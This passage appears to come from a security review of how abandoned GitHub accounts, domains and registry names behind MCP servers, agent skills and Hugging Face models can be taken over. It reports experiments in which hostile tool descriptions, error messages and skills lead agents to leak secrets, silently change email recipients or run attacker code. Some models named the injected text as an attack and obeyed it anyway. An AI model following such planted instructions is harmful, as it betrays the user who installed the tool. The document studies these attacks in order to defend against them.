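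The age of a registry also matters. Skills had existed for about five months when Holzbauer and colleagues collected them, and 73 percent of the repositories in their sample of flagged skills were between two weeks and four months old, so few owners had had much time to rename or delete an account. MCP was also new in mid-2025, as Anthropic had introduced it the previous November. CocoaPods is much older, and a similar check for missing accounts found that 6 percent of its account names were abandoned. AI tool registries may move towards that level as their early authors lose interest, but CocoaPods has a different community, and one older registry isn't enough for a forecast.

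A takeover needs four conditions to hold at once, and the surveys covered them unequally:

| Condition | Li and Gao | Holzbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A reference persists | Yes, in registry listings | Yes, in registry listings, with past downloads for Skills.sh |
| The owner has given the name up | Yes, for deleted and renamed accounts | Yes, for renamed accounts only |
| A stranger can register the name | Inferred from the missing account | Tested for repositories with five or more stars |
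| The user's software checks nothing beyond the name | No test on these servers | No test on users' machines, but both registries' install tools fetched skills from GitHub |

Li and Gao ran experiments on host applications using their own servers rather than the 516 listings. Neither team could see users' settings files, so they could not tell how many users, if any, regularly fetched the code of each server in the survey.

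### Later counts of missing repositories

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) tried to download every skill on Skills.sh that had at least 20 installations on 4 March 2026. They failed for 1,367 of 19,830 skills (7 percent) because the owners had deleted the repositories or made them private. The files behind a listing can therefore disappear even when people have used the skill. The researchers did not check whether the owners' account names were free.

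*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that, of the 17,190 servers in the official MCP Registry with a GitHub link, 2,548 linked to a repository that no longer resolved in August 2026. That is 15 percent, compared with 2.6 percent a year earlier in the four indexes Li and Gao studied. The difference may be due to the choice of registry or the passage of time. About one in seven of the dead links Li and Gao found led to a missing account, but nobody has checked whether that proportion holds in the official registry.

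Neither of the two direct surveys covered the official registry, whose first entries date from September 2025, after Li and Gao had finished collecting data. This gap is particularly important because a stranger who claims an abandoned GitHub username might also gain the right to publish in that registry.

The registry has also grown very quickly. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers in August 2026, and a snapshot from late October contained 49,562 records. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) criticises earlier MCP surveys, including Li and Gao's, for relying on a single snapshot without measuring how fast it goes out of date. The criticism also applies to the figures for claimable names. Since mid-2025, some owners will have returned, some registries may have corrected their links, and strangers may have registered some of the names. New tools arrive with active owners, which lowers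 the percentage for a while even as the number of abandoned names rises.

### Lapsed domains behind online servers

Nobody appears to have published a count of lapsed domains behind online MCP servers. Several teams have measured whether such servers respond, but a server that doesn't respond may only be switched off temporarily, and its author may still own the domain.

The largest of these studies, *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), was designed to find out which versions of the protocol servers were using. The researchers chose 1,000 online servers at random from 31,276 in the official registry and contacted each one in October and again in November 2026. They could not reach 40 servers in October and 119 in November, including 47 because of a failure at a single hosting address. Six of the 40 servers that were unreachable in October responded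 in November.

Other figures are much higher. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers 179 addresses from Smithery and the official registry, of which only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 servers found running on the internet were unreachable about three days later, and attributes this to short-lived servers on shared hosting platforms. These figures don't show how many domains could be claimed, because a server can become unreachable while its domain is still registered.

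The number of servers that don't respond isn't a reliable upper limit on how many names strangers could claim or have already claimed. A lapsed domain may have a new owner whose server answers every request, and a simple response test would count it as healthy.

Wang and colleagues found good evidence that listings remain after servers stop responding usably. Of the 86 servers that gave a usable reply in October but not in November, the registry still listed 78 at the same address. The first condition for a takeover, a persisting reference, is therefore easy to meet. The researchers did not check who owned the domains.

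A count of domains alone would also be incomplete. In their sample, 110 of the 1,000 servers had addresses supplied by a single shared hosting platform. Authors on such a platform use names under the platform's domain, which will not lapse when an author leaves. But the platform may give the departed author's name to another customer, as cloud providers did with abandoned server names. A full survey would have to check who owns each private domain and what rules each platform has for reusing names.

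CocoaPods is the nearest comparison for private domains. *Supply Chain Insecurity* reports that 83 (4.2 percent) of the 1,969 domains from which developers' machines fetched libraries had lapsed. The lapsed domains supplied 127 libraries. As with an online MCP server, the user's software had to contact the domain to get what it needed.

The 15 percent figure for lapsed domains on Maven Central is less useful here because Maven stores the packages itself, so a package stays available after its domain lapses. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues could date the lapse for 4,053 namespaces, and found that new versions appeared afterward under 547 of them. An online MCP server stops working as soon as its domain no longer leads to the author's machine, so an active author has a strong reason to renew the domain. I therefore expect a lower share of lapsed domains than on Maven, at least among servers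 with users, but that is a guess until somebody counts them.

### Whether small counts mean small risk

A tool picked at random from these registries is unlikely to have a claimable name. The chance was about 1 in 100 in Li and Gao's indexes, and lower still on Skills.sh among the cases that Holzbauer and colleagues tested. Most of the claimable skills also had few downloads. By these measures, abandoned names are a minor problem compared with the many tools that are badly written or malicious from the start.

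But an attacker doesn't pick at random. Anyone can see a skill's download count on Skills.sh, so an attacker would start with the skill that had 2,032 downloads, about 80 times the median. Earlier studies of usernames and cloud servers also suggested that abuse concentrates on names with an established reputation. It matters little to such an attacker whether the registry contains seven claimable repositories or seven hundred, as long as one has many users.

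*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an attacker using a look-alike name has to persuade each victim to install something new, whereas a repository takeover delivers the hostile version as a routine update to people who already trust the tool. A modest number of existing users may therefore be worth more to an attacker than a large number of people browsing the catalogue.

GitHub's blocks on heavily used names should remove the most attractive targets, but some remain. Among the CocoaPods repositories that a stranger could have claimed, 42 had more than 1,000 stars. Three of the apps that relied on claimable libraries each had over 100 million installations of their Android versions. No comparable case has turned up among AI tools, but Li and Gao published no user numbers for their 516 listings, which could include a widely used server.

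Past downloads are a poor measure of how many people a takeover would reach. Gao and colleagues traced 3,709 copies of Skills.sh skills in public software projects and found that developers mostly copied a skill once and rarely took later updates from the original. A hostile update might therefore reach very few of the people behind the 2,032 downloads, but anyone who installed the skill after the takeover would also receive it.

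MCP servers may be more exposed than skills, because some hosts fetch a server's code again at every start. A server with 50 such users could give an attacker more victims than a skill that 2,000 people had copied once. Registry listings can't show how many users an attacker would reach, but GitHub could make a better estimate by counting the requests that still arrive through old account names. Gu and colleagues did a similar count for Go packages, using one company's download records.

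## Whether users could see that a tool had changed hands

When a stranger took over the weather server in the earlier example, Ben's tool kept its name and its registry link. Ben might have noticed wrong forecasts, but a careful attacker would have kept them correct. Somebody would have needed a record of the server over time to catch the takeover. Two studies from 2026 built such records from the official MCP Registry. They show how often listings change, but not whether a different person made the change.

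### What changed under the same name

In August 2026 Kraishan copied the whole registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records going back to September 2025. Published versions stay unchanged, so the records form a history of each server. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the short description, installable packages and, if the server ran online, web address from each version to the next.

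About half of the 8,900 servers had changed at least one of these. In 370 cases (4.16 percent), the web address moved to a different domain or subdomain while the name in the registry stayed the same. Kraishan treats such a move as the closest visible equivalent of a rug pull, but believes most of the 370 were routine. An author may have switched hosting companies, for example. Many of the 8,900 servers don't run online and have no address to move, so the rate among online servers must be higher.

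Kraishan also reports that 40.58 percent of the servers had a "silent" change, in which the description or the destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. This is less alarming than it sounds, because any rewording of a description counts, even a corrected spelling mistake. Descriptions had changed on 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of the silent group.

The timing also suggests ordinary editing, since authors tend to spot their mistakes just after publishing. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan rightly concludes that a user's review at installation can be out of date the same day.

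According to Kraishan's automated scanner, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious weakness. In a hand-checked sample, 56 percent of the scanner's findings were correct. Kraishan argues that careless maintenance produces both the changes and the weaknesses, so the link is not evidence of takeovers.

### What the registry does not record

None of the 72,606 version records contains the tool definitions (names, descriptions and inputs) that a server sends to the host. If a new owner rewrote the description of weather_current, or changed what the tool did with the user's location, the registry would not show the change. Model Context Protocol's *experimental ext server card* describes a planned format for presenting online servers, which also leaves out tool lists on purpose.

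The registry is no better at showing a takeover of an abandoned name:

| Event | What the official registry shows |
|---|---|
| The author moves an online server to a new address | A new version with the new address |
| A stranger registers the lapsed domain of an online server | No change |
| A stranger recreates the repository behind a link | No change |
| A stranger takes over the author's old GitHub username or domain and publishes under it | A new version that looks like the author's |

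A stranger who takes over a lapsed domain has no reason to move the server, because the old address brings in the users. The 370 moves could include some takeovers but would leave out most of the kind this report covers, so the number is neither an estimate of takeovers nor an upper limit on them.

Even a routine change of address can make a later takeover possible, because a user's settings file may keep the old address long after the registry lists the new one. Wang and colleagues checked the registry histories of their 1,000 online servers and found that 984 still listed the same address after a month. Six listed a different one, although in one case the author had only added a parameter to the old address. Three of the six belonged to a single publisher, and their old addresses still responded but required a login. If that publisher gives up the old addresses, anyone who still has them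 saved will connect to whoever gets them next.

The 2,548 servers whose repositories no longer resolved are also weak evidence, because many of their owners probably still hold the account names. Even where a name can be claimed, a dead link means that no stranger is publicly using it yet. If a stranger recreated the repository, the link would work again, and anybody who monitors only broken links could not tell the takeover from a repair.

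### Eighty-nine days of registry entries

Gautam Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* follows the same registry more closely over a shorter period. Bharti used 120 snapshots covering 19,099 server names, taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, sometimes several in one day. For each server, Bharti computed one digest of the whole entry and another of the description, and looked for when each one changed.

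Of the 18,748 servers with enough snapshots to follow, 75.2 percent had entries that never changed, while the busiest 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of all changes. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries had changed in some way, and 3.3 percent had a new description.

These figures look much lower than Kraishan's, mainly because Kraishan left out servers with only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, 3,242 (15 percent) had a changed description, over a period of up to eleven months. Bharti found 6.9 percent after 89 days, so the two studies are compatible.

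Bharti also shows how easily a daily rate can mislead. On a typical day, 1.465 percent of entries changed. If the changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8 percent

The measured share was a third of that, because the same few servers kept changing.

Most servers rarely change, and an abandoned one is presumably among them, so a sudden edit after months without changes would deserve a closer look. But a reviewer who focused on the servers that had changed most in the past would probably miss it. Bharti tested that strategy for descriptions and found that rechecking the top 5 percent would have caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next.

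Bharti owns a service that judges servers by their registry descriptions. The paper recommends rechecking a description whenever its digest changes and scanning the whole registry at regular intervals, work that such a service could sell. Bharti declares this commercial interest and has published the data behind the main figures.

According to the service's non-public records, 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts applied to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. About half of those verdicts were already out of date when the service issued them, because its copy of the registry had fallen behind. A user who relied on such a verdict could have been reading about an earlier version of the server.

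### Names that disappeared and came back

On older package registries, a name that disappears and returns may have a new owner. Bharti looked for this pattern and found 778 reappearances across 764 names. The entry had changed in 43 cases, including 12 with a different description. In all the other cases the entry came back identical, which fits a temporary fault in the registry or in the copying better than a new owner.

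The snapshots had no ownership information, so Bharti could not tell whether any of the 43 had changed hands. According to the paper, a new owner would need control of the same GitHub account or domain, but a stranger who registers an abandoned username has that control. A takeover could also happen without an entry disappearing, since authors could not delete their entries.

### Why a change in the tool proves little

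Users could watch the tool itself instead of the registry, but honest developers change their tools too. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,273 released versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and dropped another 22.1 percent. A warning at every change would therefore appear so often that users would soon learn to dismiss it. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, host applications did not warn about changed definitions anyway.

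An unchanged definition also does not prove that a tool still behaves the same way. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) reports that the same call can have different effects in two releases even when their tool descriptions match. In one version of the database tool DBHub, a call altered a database in read-only mode, while a later version refused the same call. The newer release was safer in this case, but a hostile release could make the opposite change without changing the description.

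*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools' behaviour directly by recording the responses of 59 tools on 16 real servers and repeating the same requests over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently even though the researchers had kept the servers at fixed versions. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled those versions, perhaps because other software the servers relied on had changed. The method would miss a tool that sent a user's messages to an outsider while still giving the expected answers.

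Servers break down too often for a breakdown to warn users that a tool has changed hands. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried in August 2026 to start 400 servers chosen at random from those that the registry listed as npm packages for local use. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with the test program, while 53 needed login details that Afsar did not supply and 150 failed to start. A user whose server stops working for a few days and then recovers has probably seen this before and has little reason to investigate.

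### Records that would show a new owner

MCP Registry's *Repository References in server.json* describes a field for the ID that GitHub gives each repository, and mentions detecting takeovers as one possible use. The ID should stay the same when an owner renames a repository and change when somebody deletes and recreates it.

In Ben's case, the ID would have stayed the same on 4 May, when the author renamed the account. From 23 July, the old link led to the stranger's new repository, which had a different ID. The link looked the same throughout, but anyone who compared the current ID with the one from January could have told the rename from the takeover. Neither Kraishan nor Bharti made this comparison, which would be a natural next study, at least for entries that include an ID.

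GitHub also gives each account a permanent number, which a new holder of the username does not inherit. *Survey of registry namespace designs for Cargo and Crates.io* (2026), a discussion among developers of the Rust language, mentions that some publishers' usernames on Rust's package registry have already passed to different accounts, but gives no count. Mariconti and colleagues could count reused Twitter names because Twitter also gave accounts permanent numbers. A registry that stored only usernames would have no such numbers to compare.

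Account and repository ID numbers would not reveal every change of control. If an account is stolen or sold, its number and those of its repositories stay the same. An online server on a private domain may have no repository to check, but domain registration records could show a lapse and a new registration, as they did in the study of Maven Central.

### Whether a copied skill is safer

A later takeover of the source can't change a copied skill until somebody updates the copy. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used the dated change history of skill files on GitHub to measure how often people update their copies. The resulting network covers 2,193,119 adoptions, where an adoption is one repository acquiring one skill.

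The dates matter because, in a snapshot, an updated old copy looks the same as a new copy of the latest version. Seddik found that only 20.9 percent of copies picked up a later edit of their source. If a hostile edit spread like an ordinary one, about four in five existing copies would not pick it up.

That figure depends on identifying the source correctly, which is difficult. When a repository added at least ten skill files at once, Seddik looked for an earlier repository that already held at least half the skills, and treated it as the source. Seddik could check this method on 1,534 folders where an installation program had recorded the true source. The dates were nearly always right to within a week, but the method named the recorded source in only 26.7 percent of cases. It usually picked a large catalogue that held the same skills. Some copies may therefore have followed a source that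 Seddik did not identify. Gao and colleagues' finding that developers rarely took later updates is still consistent with the figure.

The same four in five copies also miss genuine fixes. Seddik contrasts this with copied program code, where earlier research found that 47 to 84 percent of copies received security fixes from the original.

For a typical skill the loss may be small, because many originals hardly change. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reports a median of two recorded revisions between the first version and the last across 3,159 skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the software engineering skills it examined on ClawHub never got a second version. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that even edits meant to improve security rarely reduced the visible risk. But the loss could be serious for someone whose copy contains a dangerous instruction that the author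 has since removed.

Copying can also prolong a takeover. Anyone who copies a skill while a stranger controls the source gets the stranger's version, and most such copies would keep that version even if the owner later recovered the name and corrected the skill. By then other people may have copied the copies. One web design skill in Seddik's network spread to 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying, so many of its users might never see a warning posted at the original.

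## Test takeovers and what agents did with a hostile tool

Researchers have tested what a stranger could do with a claimable name, but only in separate parts. One team took over abandoned names of AI models and found that two large cloud platforms would run whatever it put there. Other teams skipped the takeover, connected a hostile tool to an agent themselves and recorded what the agent did. Nobody appears to have published a test that covers both steps, from taking over a real abandoned tool name to recording what an agent does with the tool.

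### Abandoned model names on two cloud platforms

Hugging Face is the main public site for sharing AI models. Each model's full name combines the author's account name with the model's own name. Cloud companies list many of these models in their catalogues, where customers can start one in a few steps.

In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) searched the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. The two work for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They found several on each platform. On Vertex AI, the models still had a green check mark, which meant Google had verified that customers could deploy them.

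At the time, anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the old author names and uploaded a replacement model under the original model's name. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, the platform fetched the replacement, and code inside it gave them remote access to the environment where it ran. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they gained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which they describe as an initial access point into the customer's wider Azure environment. They removed the hostile code after each demonstration.

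The tests confirmed every step from an abandoned name to running code, on platforms whose owners employ large security teams. They are much weaker evidence of how many customers were at risk, because the researchers don't report how often anyone deployed the affected models.

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist, and blocks their deployment. This gives a stranger at most about a day to register an abandoned name before the block. But a scan for missing accounts, like the surveys of tool registries, can't detect a name that a stranger has already registered. Saraf and Balassiano do not say whether Google's scan also checks that the account is the original one.

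### Why some takeovers follow an outage and others don't

Saraf and Balassiano explain the difference with an invented company, DentalAI, that publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. If the company deletes its Hugging Face account, the model disappears, every program that requests it gets an error, and developers have a reason to replace it.

Now suppose another company buys DentalAI, transfers the model to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. A redirect keeps the old name working, but as on GitHub, only until a stranger registers the old account and uploads a model under the old name. Programs that use the old name then fetch the stranger's model without showing their users an error.

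The transfer does no harm while the old account exists, because nobody else can use its name. Deleting the account afterwards looks like sensible housekeeping, but it lets someone else take the name. Ben's weather server changed hands in the same way, except that its author gave up the old name by renaming an account.

The researchers also searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of projects, including several well-known ones, that referred to claimable model names. Some of the models had disappeared, while others still worked through forwarding. The names appeared in working code, default settings, documentation and example notebooks. The number of people at risk could be much smaller or larger than the number of projects, since the code in an old example may never run, while a default setting in a popular project affects everyone who doesn't change it. Kaggle, Google's site for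 data scientists, also offered several affected models that it had taken from Hugging Face.

### What carries over from models to tools

A listing in an index registry of AI tools, like one in a cloud company's model catalogue, can outlast the account that holds the files. Registry operators can therefore reasonably take the Unit 42 tests as a warning.

The consequences differ because a stranger's model ran in a rented cloud environment, whereas many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. A tool also supplies text that the agent's model reads, including its description and its replies. A stranger can use this text to try to make the agent misuse other tools. How much the stranger needs the model's cooperation depends on the kind of tool:

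| Kind of tool | What the stranger gets without misleading the model | What requires the model to go along |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server on the user's computer | Code that runs when the host starts the server | Misuse of the agent's other tools |
| MCP server reached online | Whatever the host sends to the server | Access to the user's files and other tools |
| Agent skill | Usually nothing | Nearly everything, since the agent has to follow the skill's text |

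Ben's server runs on his laptop. Unless he has confined it, the stranger's program can act as soon as the host starts it, before the model reads anything. Even a model that resisted every trick would not protect him from that. It would help Dev, whose server runs on somebody else's machine, and anyone who uses skills. The tests below measure how well models resist tricks, so they matter most for online servers and skills.

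### Four hosts in mid-2025

Li and Gao tested four host applications: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They ran each with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Claude Desktop, which worked only with the Claude model. They repeated each attack five times on each of the ten pairings.

Some of the attacks hid instructions in a tool's description, and others put them in an error message that the tool returned when the agent called it. In both cases the researchers tried to make the agent misuse the host's built-in tools (for example, to read a private file), reveal the conversation and the host's own instructions, and misuse tools from other servers.

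Success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Of the 60 combinations of pairing, method and aim, 38 succeeded in all five runs and three failed in all five. Adding up the runs behind the published percentages gives these totals:

| Model | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through error messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
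| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44 of 45 | 43 of 45 |

Five runs are too few to measure a rate. An attack that works one time in three would still fail five times in a row in about 13 percent of such tests:

(2/3)⁵ = 0.13

Li and Gao present the runs as proof that the attacks are feasible and make no wider claim about how often they succeed. GPT-4o often ignored the hostile text. In its visible reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the instructions as abnormal, then followed them anyway.

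Hosts fetched a server's tool descriptions again when the application restarted, when the user switched the server off and on, or when the settings changed, depending on the host, but none validated the new text. If a stranger took over a server and rewrote its descriptions, the agent would receive the new version after the next restart without the user having to approve it.

A hostile tool could also do harm without being used. In one test, its description included an instruction for the model to change the recipient whenever the user sent an email through a different, legitimate tool. This worked in most pairings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. By default, Cursor and Windsurf showed only a short confirmation that the email had been sent, so the user would not have seen the wrong address. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the email, but other times displayed a refusal and sent it anyway. In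 Ben's case, a stranger could keep the forecasts correct and use the weather server's description to interfere with his email.

### What changed with the models of 2026

Some newer models resist hostile descriptions far better. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attacks on 18 models in July 2026. They ran each model through eleven frameworks (software kits for building agents) and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. In every test, they connected the agent to an honest server and a hostile one and gave it an ordinary task. They had planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a test server to record anything sent to the attacker.

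Over the whole experiment, 22.9 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. It was 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

Most successful attacks counted as successes because the agent made a call that served the attacker. The secret reached the test server in 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks. That count understates the possible harm because many of the hostile tools were built only to record the call, not to send anything onwards.

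Comparing these rates with Li and Gao's would be misleading because the attacks and the definitions of success were different. Comparisons within the 2026 study are more reliable, and they show that a newer model isn't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of 14.5 percent, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, had a rate of 1.9 percent. But the rate doubled from 21.6 percent for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7 percent for Mistral Large 3.

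An earlier benchmark, MCPTox, tested 20 agent set-ups against tools from 45 real MCP servers and found that more capable models were often easier to exploit, according to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026). One plausible reason is that models that follow instructions well also follow hostile ones well. The low rates for Anthropic's newest models suggest that training can overcome this tendency, but Shaikh and Montaruli used published attack techniques that may have appeared in the models' training. A new attack designed for a particular model might succeed more often.

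Even a model that recognises an attack may carry it out. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 described the hostile text as an injected instruction and then made the tool call. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done much the same a year earlier.

The software around the models improved much less. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found none that examined tool descriptions or compared them with earlier versions. For nine of the twelve set-ups, attack rates were between 23 and 26 percent. One of the exceptions, the framework Pydantic AI, had a rate of 16.6 percent because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the 45 attacks. This check would not stop a takeover, because after a stranger replaces the weather server there is still only one tool called weather_current.

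In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried four types of attack on seven finished applications rather than on frameworks. Six of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the seven did not check the text that servers supplied. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed the contents of a call and asked for approval before making it, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full, so stolen data could be out of view.

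Huang and colleagues hardly varied the model, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli varied both and found much larger differences between models, although they tested frameworks without the approval windows of a finished application. The framework still mattered for some models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

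### Hostile repositories and skills

Agents look much less safe when they fetch a whole repository or skill. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fetch popular projects by name. The model often invented a wrong account name, and the agent then fetched a hostile copy that the researchers had prepared. Although the invented names had no previous owner, the agents' behavior after fetching the files is relevant to takeovers, because a stranger who controls an abandoned name can supply the same kind of files.

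Six coding applications, in eight set-ups, fetched the hostile repository in 89 of 160 runs. In 55 of those 89 runs (62 percent), the agent carried out the hidden instructions, sometimes by running the attacker's code on the computer. The attack succeeded more often with skills. The assistants OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw fetched the hostile skill in 96 of 100 runs and did what the attacker wanted in 90.

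The share of fetched files that led to harm is the more useful figure for a takeover, because the user already has the right name and the fetch will normally succeed. The high figure for skills isn't surprising, since an agent loads a skill to follow its instructions. Hostile text in a skill can therefore look like part of the task, while in a tool description it has to divert the model from its task.

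The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Codex, which were recent at the time but older than the best performers in Shaikh and Montaruli's July tests. Newer models may also do better with skills, but Shaikh and Montaruli did not test skills, so those models' low rates for hostile tool descriptions don't establish this.

### What a takeover adds

Except for the Unit 42 tests, all these experiments started with a hostile tool already connected or an agent about to fetch one. Their results apply equally to a tool whose author was malicious from the start. The experiments did not measure how likely a takeover is.

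A takeover gives the attacker an existing connection and the user's decisions about the old tool, which a new malicious tool would not have at first. An MCP server's entry in the settings file can include access keys for other services, which the host passes to the server when the server starts. If the host fetches a stranger's version under the same entry, that version would receive the same keys. Some hosts also let users allow particular tools to run without confirmation. If Ben gave weather_current this permission in February, it would presumably still apply in July, since the name in his settings had not changed.

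An attacker who takes over a name also has less need to write persuasive text. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a related system through which websites offer tools to agents, and compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description were mostly less effective or about as effective on the newer models. Two attacks on the way tools are registered worked every time on the older models and in 94 and 100 percent of tests on the newer ones. A stranger who holds an abandoned name can benefit from the same weakness, because the agent has good reason to call a tool that the user installed.

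Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about hostile tools to four organisations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that "the attacker must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation for the framework AutoGen describes such servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the framework Haystack, expected users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service. Relying on vetting is reasonable while the person the user vetted still controls the server, but it doesn't protect against a takeover, in which somebody else gains control later. The developers of MCP's official software kit answered that the host should review each tool call, but most of the hosts in these tests left that work to the user or the model.

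### Tools that remain in a conversation

Removing a server from the settings doesn't remove every reference to it, because hosts save old conversations that mention the tools the agent used. Li and Gao removed a server and then continued an earlier conversation. When the current list contained no suitable tool, the model sometimes picked the removed one from the conversation history. Windsurf had the fewest such cases and Cline the most. None of the four hosts checked whether the tool still existed before trying to call it.

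The calls failed, so nobody received the user's data. In these tests, the failures at worst led the model to choose a wrong tool for the next step. The reference could be more dangerous if another connected server offered a tool with the same name, since Cursor had already sent calls to the wrong server when two names matched. Li and Gao did not test that combination.

A saved conversation also contains the tool's earlier replies. Li and Gao's attacks used replies to carry hostile instructions, so a user who removes a suspect tool would be safer starting a new conversation too. These tests used models and hosts from mid-2025. A fix would be simple, because the host already has the current list of tools and could check each call against it.

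### Names that a model learned in training

An agent can also get an outdated name from its model, which learned package and repository names from text written before its training ended. If an owner gives up a name after that, the registry can correct its own listing but not the model. The company that trains the model can correct the name only in a later version, and people may keep using the old version for years.

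Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, gave 439,138 programming requests to four models that are now old, two from OpenAI and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Owners had marked between 2.6 and 4.7 percent of the recommended packages as no longer maintained. The models also recommended many npm packages that their owners had since deleted. A deleted package can't harm anyone while its name is empty, but Li and Gao point out that the owner could publish completely different code under that name.

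They found one clear case of a claimable name. A model recommended a web domain that was for sale and had once belonged to a software project whose npm package still had 433 downloads a week. They had expected to find more cases among add-ons for GitHub's automated build system, where a model might recommend an add-on's address from before its author renamed the account. Fewer than 1 percent of the recommended add-ons had moved in this way, and all of the old account names still existed, so none could be claimed at the time, although someone new may already have held some of them.

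Models from 2026 still suggest names of packages that have been removed from registries. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers from five models in April, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. At least 23 of the suggested names had belonged to malicious packages that npm or PyPI later removed. Another 15 had belonged to npm packages that were published and then withdrawn.

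These numbers are small compared with the 2,282 names that the models had invented. They also overstate how many names a stranger could claim, because 13 of the 23 malicious names were on npm, which had put its own empty packages under them. The models may also have invented the malicious names rather than remembered them, since people who publish malware choose plausible names and a model may come up with the same ones.

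Churilov asked the models for code without letting them look anything up. An agent that checks the registry before installing a package would avoid many of these mistakes, but only if no stranger has registered the name.

Security software that learns from past data can have the same weakness. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) trained a program to flag suspicious Python packages, using a reference list of 15,000 names and details such as the number of maintainers. The paper warns that if a package is abandoned and someone quietly takes it over after training, the program may keep treating its name as safe. It suggests refreshing the list of popular packages monthly and retraining the program quarterly, but its own system does neither.

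## Reported attacks and how many involved abandoned names

Attackers repeatedly targeted users of AI tools in 2026, but none of the cases below is a confirmed malicious takeover of an abandoned MCP server, skill or plugin name. In most, the attackers created new names that looked familiar. In the case closest to a takeover, a security company, AIR, reportedly registered addresses that hundreds of working skills still relied on.

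| Case in 2026 | Who held the name before | Given up? | Who registered it | Documented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clones of popular skills (July) | Nobody, as far as is known | No | The attacker | Malware that stole passwords and keys; number of victims unknown |
| Fake MCP servers for cryptocurrency exchanges (November) | Nobody, as far as is known | No | The attackers | About $49,900 received by the attackers' wallets |
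| Fake extensions on Open VSX (August) | Nobody, as far as is known | No | The attackers, with the real publishers later moving to claim the names | Malware; number of victims unknown |
| Placeholder domains cited in skills (September) | Unclear, but not the skills' authors | Unclear | Unclear | Redirects to scams; number of victims unknown |
| Scope squatting on ClawHub (June) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
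| Package name invented by an AI model | Nobody | No | A researcher | None |
| AIR's test skill (June) | Nobody, as far as is known | No | AIR | Email addresses collected in a test |
| Dead links inside working skills | Unclear, probably various owners | Probably, in many cases | AIR | None known |

### New names that looked familiar

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the largest case. On 2 July an attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name very close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it. Three days later, the copied skills, which were still harmless, had their first installations on Skills.sh.

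On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide with instructions for the agent to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task, and the agent opened the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. By then six of the skills had 46,600 installations in total, and the leading one was eighth on the registry's trending list.

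The total passed 1.7 million installations before GitHub and Vercel, the company that runs Skills.sh, removed the skills on 2 August. This total does not measure how many people were affected, because Skills.sh counts installations rather than users and the total combines several skills that referred to one another. Zenity Labs does not know the number of victims.

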